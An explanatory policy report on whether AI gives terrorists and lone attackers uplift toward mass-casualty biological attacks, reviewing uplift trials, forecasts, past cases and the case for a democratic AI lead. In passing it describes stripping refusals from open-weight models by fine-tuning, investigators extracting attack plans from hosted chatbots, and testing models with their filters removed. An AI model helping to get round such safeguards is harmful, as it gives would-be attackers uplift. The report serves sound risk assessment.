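# Misuse of advanced AI by non-state actors, and the argument that democracies should lead in AI

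## Three claims about AI and security, and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that write, program and answer expert questions are now a matter of national security. They could put skills that used to take years of study, or a large staff, within reach of a small group that wants to kill people. They are also a source of military and economic power, over which the United States and China compete. Three claims run through the policy debate:

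- Capable AI could help terrorists, criminals and lone attackers do harm on a large scale.
- Democracies should lead in AI, so that authoritarian states do not gain military and political dominance from it.
- AI capabilities will reach those states unless somebody stops them.

Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, bases her argument for the claim about misuse on her own interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They told her that the group began using AI years ago. She also cites the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, whose investigators reported in November 2026 that they had obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, is more cautious. He also expects AI to help violent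 groups, by lowering the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning, but he does not expect it to transform terrorism overnight.

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, is a prominent advocate of a democratic lead. According to Semafor's summary of his January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, favours a looser arrangement. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes his plan for an American-led body that would share the technology with countries and companies that follow its rules, though he also argues that no single country should dominate AI.

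Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, makes the fullest case that capabilities will spread unless governments act. The company argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones by obtaining American chips despite US export law and by using American models' answers to copy them. It wants the US government to close both routes. Anthropic competes with those developers and stands to gain from the measures it recommends, which is a reason to check its evidence but not to dismiss it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, likens the company's position to religious dogma that ignores contrary evidence.

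### Models, weights and who holds them

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train it rather than writing its rules by hand. During training, their computers run the program on vast amounts of text and other data, and adjust millions or billions of numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and can also train it further on new examples to change how it behaves, which is called fine-tuning. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

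With a hosted model, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud provider, and users reach the model through a website, an app or their own software. The company can watch for suspicious use, close an account, or fix a flaw for all users at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. (Most developers who release weights keep the training data and code private, so open-weight is not quite the same as open source.) The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, stresses that a release is irreversible. A website can take down its copy, which will deter casual users, but a determined person will find another. The report also gives the case for openness. Researchers can study an open-weight model closely, a hospital can run one without sending patient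 records to an outside company, and poorer countries can adapt one they could never afford to train.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, and limit who can use the most capable systems. Most of these measures depend on the company controlling the servers. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without filters or account monitoring. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them.

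Uplift is the ability a person gains from AI beyond what the internet and other tools already provide. An uplift study measures it by giving the same task to people with AI and people without it. The comparison matters because a model that repeats a textbook may look alarming but add nothing. AI may also add little where the obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing.

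Marginal risk, which applies the same reasoning to a release, is the risk that a model adds to that from the models and information already available. Bengio and colleagues point out that a test based on marginal risk can miss how small increases add up. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the risk of some kind of attack by 5 per cent over the previous model. A regulator who looks at each release alone might approve them all, yet after ten releases the risk would be about 1.63 times (1.05¹⁰) its starting level.

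Compute means the chips and computing time that developers need to train AI models and run them for users. Chips are physical goods made by a small number of firms, so governments can control them more easily than ideas or talent. Export controls, which are laws that forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a license for it, are the main American tool for holding China back. Developers can get around a shortage of compute through distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities. Distillation is standard and often harmless, and the dispute is over developers who open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect a competitor's outputs. Securing a model's weights does not prevent this, because distillation needs only the answers that a hosted model gives its users.

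### Why people argue the claims together

Terrorists and foreign armies can download the same AI models if the weights are public. Anthropic says that Chinese developers often release capable models with open weights, and that "any state or non-state actor" can then strip out the safeguards. It also says that the Chinese army already buys commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. If this is right, measures that slow Chinese developers would weaken a rival army and also limit what terrorists can download.

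Democratic leadership in AI is less closely linked to preventing terrorist misuse than it seems. To a terrorist, it matters whether a capable model is open, but not which country it came from. Two American companies, Meta and OpenAI, have also released open-weight models. The four chatbots in the Government Accountability Office's tests were all American and all hosted, so a longer American lead would not by itself have changed the result.

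The claims also conflict. If two countries race for the lead, their companies have a reason to skimp on the safeguards that keep AI from terrorists. Bengio and colleagues define a "race to the bottom" as competition that drives competitors to cut safety precautions step by step. Anthropic acknowledges this danger, writing that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Its proposed solution is a lead large enough to give the leader time to be careful.

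That answer works only if the leader spends its spare time on safety rather than on going faster, and if the country behind doesn't respond to export controls by hurrying more and taking fewer precautions. The length of the lead doesn't show whether either condition will be met. A national lead also doesn't reduce competition at home. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are a few weeks apart, each is under pressure from the other two, however far behind the Chinese developers are.

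A person can therefore accept the claim about misuse and reject the other two. Someone who mainly fears a terrorist attack with a biological weapon might conclude that the United States and China share an interest in preventing one, and that competition between them makes that harder.

### Non-state actors

In this report, a non-state actor is a person or group that acts without a government's authority and might use AI to do harm, such as a terrorist group, a criminal gang, a cult or a lone attacker. Political scientists use the term more broadly. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, counts AI companies among the powerful non-state actors. The distinction between state and non-state actors is also not always clear, since some hackers work sometimes for a government and sometimes for themselves, and some governments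 tolerate gangs that attack only foreigners.

These actors have little in common except that they are not governments, and what AI could do for them depends on their aims and resources. A criminal gang wants money, so it needs victims who can pay and has no obvious use for a weapon that kills thousands. It may have good programmers and plenty of money to hire more. An armed group such as Boko Haram wants territory and political power. It has fighters, income and years of combat experience, so help with planning or equipment may be more useful to it than help with exotic weapons. A cult that believes the world should end may have fewer limits on what it is willing to do, and a rich one can buy equipment and recruit scientists. A lone attacker usually has little money and nobody to ask for advice, so a patient, knowledgeable assistant might help him most, though he also has no colleagues to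 share the practical work.

A single figure for "the uplift that AI gives to terrorists" would mean little, because uplift depends on the group and the model. A group that already has experts gains little from a model that only explains things, but it may gain a great deal from one that does the work itself.

### Democratic and authoritarian states

A policy that favours democracies needs a way to identify them. The best-known attempts rely on scores from country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts 179 countries into four types, using data from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts.

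| Type | What defines it | Countries, end of 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, with courts and a legislature that check the government and protect civil liberties | 31 | Denmark, Japan, Australia |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair elections, with weaker checks on the government | 56 | United States, Brazil, Poland |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that fall short of free and fair | 57 | India, Russia, Hungary |
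| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the country's rulers | 35 | China, Saudi Arabia, North Korea |

That makes 87 democracies and 92 autocracies. But the scores contain measurement error, and 21 countries are so close to the dividing line that they could belong on either side. Nord and colleagues say the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Among the 21 countries, Kenya and Nigeria are classified as democracies, and Mexico and Indonesia as autocracies.

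China is near the bottom of the scale, so this uncertainty does not affect its classification. Anthropic says that it concentrates on the Chinese Communist Party because no other authoritarian regime is as able to use frontier AI to entrench its rule. Borderline cases matter when a government has to decide which countries belong on the leading side, and so which may buy chips or use the best models. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as the middle powers of AI. V-Dem classifies India and Hungary, an EU member, as electoral autocracies, and places the Gulf monarchies among the least democratic states in the world. A rule that admitted only democracies would therefore exclude several of America's partners. If the rule admitted them because they are allies, it would need a justification other than democracy.

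A country's politics can also change while the chips stay where they are. In 2025 the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. Nord and colleagues found that the power of Congress to restrain the president fell by a third that year, while the quality of elections held steady. The United States is still far more democratic than China. But part of the argument for a democratic lead is that courts, legislatures and voters will stop a government from turning AI on its own people, so the argument weakens as those checks weaken. According to The Decoder, Amodei himself wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries."

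### AI in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models available to the public. These models now work as agents, meaning they carry out long tasks with little supervision. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models have also become better at computer security. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Attackers could use the same ability to find flaws and break into systems.

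Private companies pay for most AI development in the United States. Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. For now, then, a "democratic lead" is the lead of a few firms that largely decide for themselves what to build and who can use it. In May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent.

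China is the only other country with developers near the frontier, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best hosted American models. If that pattern holds, anyone will before long be able to download a model with abilities that only hosted American models have today. But it may not hold, as Anthropic observes that Chinese developers seem to be starting to keep their best models to themselves. The Chinese state could still use those models, but a terrorist group could no longer simply download them.

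## How AI could help a small group cause mass harm

Anyone who wants to kill thousands of people has to get several things right. He has to keep that intent for as long as the work takes, which may be months. He needs to know what to make and have the practical skill to make it. He has to get materials and equipment, then deliver the weapon so that it reaches people and still works. He also has to avoid detection throughout. Failure at any one of these usually stops the attack.

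Most of the debate is about biological weapons, because a contagious disease could keep killing people long after the attack. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", though he thinks the same reasoning applies to cyberattacks and to chemical and nuclear weapons.

AI could help with most of the steps, though with some more than others. It can most easily provide knowledge, since chatbots already answer questions. Practical skill is harder to provide. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, imagines a future model acting as a "lab coach" that helps a novice work out why an experiment failed, and an "ops coach" that helps plan the operation and keep it secret. No chatbot can supply equipment or a sample. Using AI can also make an attacker more likely to be detected, but only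 if the model is hosted, so that its developer can monitor its use.

In all of this, AI makes a known route easier to follow rather than opening a new one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the danger this way, citing a lack of credible claims that an AI system had suggested a previously unknown path to a biological weapon.

### A simple model

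The steps fit into a short formula:

expected attacks = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

An attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of obtaining the materials and a 20 per cent chance of managing the laboratory work, and that nothing else can go wrong. His overall chance is 2 per cent. An AI tutor that raises the laboratory figure to 80 per cent raises his overall chance to 8 per cent. Even a perfect tutor couldn't raise it above 10 per cent, because he would still fail to get the materials nine times out of ten. Controls on materials therefore remain useful however good the tutor becomes.

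The number of attempts matters just as much as the success rate. If there are ten independent attempts in a decade (also an invented number), a 2 per cent success rate gives 0.2 expected attacks and an 18 per cent chance of at least one. An 8 per cent rate gives 0.8 expected attacks and a 57 per cent chance. If easier laboratory work also led three times as many people to try, thirty independent attempts at 8 per cent would give 2.4 expected attacks and a 92 per cent chance of at least one.

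Modest help from AI with every step of an attack can increase a small group's chance of success more than extensive help with one step. If an attack requires six independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the overall chance is 1.6 per cent. Making one step certain to succeed would double that chance, while raising all six to 70 per cent would increase it more than sevenfold, to 11.8 per cent.

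Multiplying the figures is only correct if each one is the chance of passing a step for somebody who has passed the others. A person who has mastered the laboratory work is probably more capable and determined than most, so he is more likely to manage the rest. Righetti raised his estimate of operational success for this reason after several reviewers of an early draft pointed out the problem.

His report replaces the invented numbers with estimates for one scenario only, in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He puts the chance of this at 0.15 per cent a year. He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers to plan. On these assumptions, the chance rises to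 about 1 per cent a year, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. These figures for deaths are averages over many years with no attack and a rare year with perhaps millions of dead.

These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the scenario with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent a year, and the lower end equals his central estimate without such AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the work. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1 per cent without such AI and 0.6 per cent with it.

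### Aum Shinrikyo, the anthrax letters and al-Qaeda

Believers and sceptics draw on the same few precedents. Peter Bergen, a terrorism researcher at the think tank New America, reviewed them in September 2026 in CTC Sentinel, a journal published at the US Military Academy at West Point.

Aum Shinrikyo was an apocalyptic Japanese cult with tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars. It recruited talented scientists and, by one estimate that Righetti cites, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. It tried several times to make biological agents, including anthrax, and failed. It then turned to sarin, a nerve gas, and released it on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people, or 14 by Amodei's count, and injuring hundreds more.

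Aum had ample funds, scientists and, for years, the intent to kill, but its biological work failed because it lacked the practical skill. To a sceptic, this shows that such resources and intent are not enough. An AI that could answer questions with an expert's knowledge, as often as asked, might have helped with the practical steps. Some of the experts in Righetti's study thought the cult might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible at the time, though nobody can settle that now.

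In the weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The letters carried Islamist slogans, but the FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government and had access to its secure laboratories, had acted alone. He already had the knowledge, skill and materials that Aum lacked. The low death toll is only weak evidence of how much harm such a person could do, because it is not clear that he was trying to kill as many people as possible.

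Al-Qaeda wanted nuclear and chemical weapons but made almost no progress. Before September 11, Osama bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist who had lost his post because of his militant views. Bin Laden claimed to have material for a nuclear bomb, and the scientist sketched how to build one. The claim was almost certainly false, and al-Qaeda had very likely bought radioactive waste. Its branch in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. The CIA officer who led operations against the network told Bergen that the blasts were killing people but the chlorine was not.

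The Islamic State, which grew out of that branch, had far more resources. It had about 30,000 fighters, attracted 40,000 recruits from abroad and taxed a population larger than New York City's. Between 2015 and 2017 it made mustard gas, but only at low concentrations.

### Bergen's case

Bergen concludes that people have exaggerated the threat of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction for 25 years, and that the exaggeration did more harm than the weapons. After the anthrax letters, Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. Fear that Saddam Hussein might arm al-Qaeda helped lead the United States to invade Iraq. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 civilians and 4,418 American service members. The war also led some of Saddam's former officials to join al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, creating the alliance it was meant to prevent.

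Terrorists have easier ways to kill than biological weapons. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot 49 people dead at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. That is about ten times as many as died from the anthrax letters, which were the work of one of the country's leading specialists. This difference is a good reason to expect most attackers to keep using guns and vehicles. It is a weaker guide to the worst case, because an epidemic, unlike a gunman, can kill people far from where the attack began. None of the attacks in this history used a contagious agent.

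Bergen nevertheless thinks that the barriers may be falling. Terrorists are often well educated, and engineering is the most common subject among those who went to university. In August 2026, scientists at Stanford University announced 16 new viruses that an AI program had designed. The viruses were not pathogens and could be used to kill disease-causing bacteria, but Bergen sees this kind of design as another route to biological agents, though he accepts that the work is highly complex and needs special laboratories. He also cites a 2022 experiment in which a drug company's software proposed thousands of potentially toxic chemicals within hours. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism and technology, replied at the time that a list of chemicals is not a weapon, because there is no guarantee that anyone can make the chemicals or that they will be stable.

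He also finds today's warnings more believable than those of the Bush years because they come from the leaders of AI companies rather than politicians. This is the weakest part of his case. An executive who says his product could help build a weapon is also saying how powerful it is, and the officials who warned about Iraq appear to have been genuinely afraid. He cites a warning from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman that some AI systems now outperform virologists with PhDs on questions about laboratory procedures. That deserves attention whoever says it, but it concerns answering questions, whereas Aum struggled with the practical work.

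### Intent and ability

Amodei suspects that such attacks have been so rare because mass killing needs both motive and ability, and people with one tend to lack the other. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a great deal to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these. Ivins was an exception, and so was Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who mailed bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly two decades. If AI can walk an ordinary person through the whole process, it gives the expert's ability to loners who lack the expert's reasons for restraint.

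Readers can use Righetti's estimates to check how much depends on this theory. He divides the people who could afford the equipment into three groups. The figures before each arrow are for today, and those after it assume AI helps with laboratory work and planning.

| Group | People worldwide | Could make a virus in a laboratory | Would try in a given year, per million able to | Share of the total risk |
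|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory PhD | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 70% → 18% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 23% → 63% |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 8% → 19% |

The shares in the last column come from multiplying his central estimates together, including those for operational success. They are rounded, so they don't all add up to 100. Most of the risk today comes from a small number of experts, but with capable AI, most of it comes from graduates, because there are so many of them.

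Amodei thinks experts have less motive, whereas Righetti assumes that they are ten times as likely as graduates to try, partly because people who expect to succeed are more willing to start. The shift towards novices still occurs under this assumption. The argument that AI raises the risk therefore holds even if ability and motive aren't negatively correlated, provided that there are very many unskilled people and a few of them have the motive.

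Amodei thinks the best objection is that bad actors might not use AI to spread disease even if they could. Disease might well infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and is hard to aim at a chosen enemy. The work might also take months, and most disturbed individuals lack the patience for that. He calls this "very flimsy protection", since motives can change and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have been patient. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk over a few years and millions of people.

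Some evidence supports the objection. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, and Righetti says one reason was the danger to their own side. Covid-19 does not seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons. A lone attacker has fewer allies to protect, so he may not show the same restraint.

Patience also limits attackers, but AI could reduce how much they need. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, based on past bomb plots, expert surveys and other evidence, with diets and gym memberships as a rough check. Of those who put in a month, about 32 per cent would last three months and 8 per cent a year. On this estimate, an AI that cut a year's work to three months would let four times as many finish, even if it made none of them more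 skilled.

Research on how terrorist organisations adopt new technology raises a different doubt. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke argue that violent groups weigh a new tool's benefits against its risks rather than rushing to adopt it, and may decide that a simple drone does the job better than an AI-guided one. They add that early experiments are often flawed and that groups use a new tool effectively only after a period of adjustment, so it doesn't transform their attacks right away.

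They also stress tacit knowledge. The Islamic State learned by trial and error to build increasingly lethal vehicle bombs. The quality of these bombs fell during the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers were being killed. The need for secrecy is another obstacle. Members of a group have to communicate to plan, and the police might intercept any message. Broekaert and Clarke think chatbots could ease this problem, because a plotter who can ask a chatbot has less need to contact an experienced member.

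They conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe, but makes more likely ones, such as propaganda and operational planning, only moderately more severe. They use the term "Gray Swan", meaning an unlikely but foreseeable event, for a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon that AI has helped to optimise. Subrahmanian and his co-author Daniel Byman take a similar view.

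This is good evidence about organisations, but Amodei's main worry is about individuals. A lone attacker can't lose engineers or argue with comrades, though nobody will replace him if he gives up. Doubts about intent also don't refute the claim that AI raises the risk. If Righetti's estimates of how many people would try are ten times too high, the risk is a tenth of what he calculates both with and without AI, and AI still multiplies it by about seven. Such doubts are a reason to think the danger is small in absolute terms, but it is hard to say how small because his 90 per cent range for intent among biologists runs from 0.03 to 3 per million a year.

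### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event of any kind would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70 per cent and the public at 35 per cent. Few respondents were thinking mainly of terrorists. They most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer expected deliberate use of AI as a weapon, which ranked alongside transport accidents.

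Experts in the survey also estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks over three rounds. According to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, the experts gave a 21 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from weapons and cyberattacks between 2025 and 2030. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) explains that an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The 21 per cent therefore covers a very expensive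 wave of computer crime as well as attacks that cause mass deaths.

Forecasts about disease alone are far lower. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. That rose to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which covers the same survey, adds a forecast that allows for countermeasures. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4 per cent if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get round and the law required makers of synthetic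 DNA to screen customers and orders.

Such forecasts have had one direct test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of those with AI would complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off at 40 per cent, and superforecasters were closest at 16 per cent. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk* that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament also generally rated catastrophic biological risks lower than specialists did.

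After the result, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, including laboratory accidents, fell only slightly, from 0.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They didn't expect that soon, predicting that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. But Parry and colleagues note that AI's performance on written tests of biological knowledge and reasoning has been improving faster than most forecasters expected.

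## Trials of AI assistance with biological weapons tasks

Several experiments have tested whether AI helps people with the work involved in making a biological weapon. The largest is the trial that most forecasters misjudged. In some experiments, novices did several times better with AI, while in others AI made no reliable difference. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in the tasks, the scoring and the age of the models.

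### How an uplift trial works

Experimenters recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, usually novices, and randomly assign them to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Graders then score the work, ideally without knowing which group produced it. Without random assignment, the AI group might score higher only because more motivated or more able people chose to use AI.

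Internet-only groups have become harder to run because search engines now put AI answers above their results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked AI tools on both the participants' laptops and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group still reported occasional help from AI.

Experimenters cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues point out that even publishing a study of AI assistance with weapons might break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often use harmless stand-in tasks that need similar skills. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that such a task must first of all be safe, even when someone gets it wrong.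 They also want it to be so hard that almost nobody succeeds without AI, since a task that everyone can finish leaves no room for improvement, and to resemble something that a particular kind of attacker would need to do.

The label "uplift study" covers very different designs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because the label doesn't specify the study's design, what was measured or whether AI helped or hindered. In a planning test, experts grade a written plan, while in a laboratory test participants have to produce something and an instrument measures whether they did.

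Most trials are small, and with ten people it is easy to miss a large effect or to find one by chance. Trials are also slow and expensive. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates that the trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers release several generations of models in that time, so the results describe AI that is already out of date.

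### The first planning studies

Researchers took up the question after a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots took less than an hour to name possible pandemic pathogens and suggest how to obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether a search engine would have done as well.

Two studies published in 2024 compared people who had a chatbot with people who did not. The research institute RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a chatbot too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans were about equally viable (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 64 per cent of the time). OpenAI's study of its GPT-4 model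 involved 100 people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes the gain in accuracy as mild at most and not statistically significant. Both results are now dated. RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023, which could do far less than today's.

Anthropic found a larger effect in 2025 when it tested its Claude Opus 4 model without the relevant safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that the model gave people "substantial assistance" on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with the internet alone. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it couldn't rule that out.

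Anthropic has an obvious interest in the results of tests on its own product, though this result cost it money and effort. Small samples are a bigger problem. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier uplift studies for samples of only 8 to 10 people. Developers also publish too little for outsiders to check their results. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of developers' reports on chemical and biological tests, which found that none fully met a common standard.

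### In the laboratory

Somebody still has to carry out a good plan. In December 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues reported a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Over three days, ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory each tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. All ten could use the internet, and five of them could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

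Three of the five participants with AI completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With so few participants, chance could explain the difference. If AI had made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the AI group about 26 per cent of the time. The experimenters also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison less clear. They present the study as a test of whether anyone can measure this kind of uplift, and they found no statistically significant effect.

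The researchers' observations are more useful than the totals. In early sessions they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, expecting novices to prefer it to text. People found it distracting, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to solve that problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

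Hong and colleagues ran a far larger trial in the summer of 2025. Righetti, who made the estimates of bioterrorism risk, was one of its two senior authors. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring liquids precisely, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included things they didn't need. The 77 people in the AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

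The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent). The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times that of the internet-only group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). These results are consistent with AI greatly reducing the success rate, having no effect, or raising it to more than two and a half times the internet-only rate.

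The trial was a weak test because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for 18.8 per cent to succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a task that hardly anybody can do without AI, but such a task is no better at revealing a difference if hardly anybody can do it with AI either. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, explains that single tasks are better for detecting a difference, because completing the whole set requires success at every one.

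The results for individual tasks, and for the steps within them, look more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent grew cells to the required standard, against 55.3 per cent of the internet-only group. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7 against 62.5 per cent). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet-only group.

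After seeing the results, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. The estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5 per cent. For completing all three central tasks, the estimated ratio was only 1.32. A ratio of 1.42 on each of three independent tasks would multiply to nearly 2.9, so this trial gives no sign that small gains compound. The AI models probably helped novices a little, and probably did not multiply their success several times over. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they had seen the result and one another's forecasts.

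### Written tests in 2026

In the same month as Hong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues reported a much bigger effect on work that people can do entirely at a computer. Their trial, a project of the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used eight sets of biology problems, some taking up to 13 hours. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, switching between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each.

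Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues had expert results for four of the question sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use AI. *Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical commentary on the trial, gives the novices' accuracy as about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it, so those with AI still got most answers wrong.

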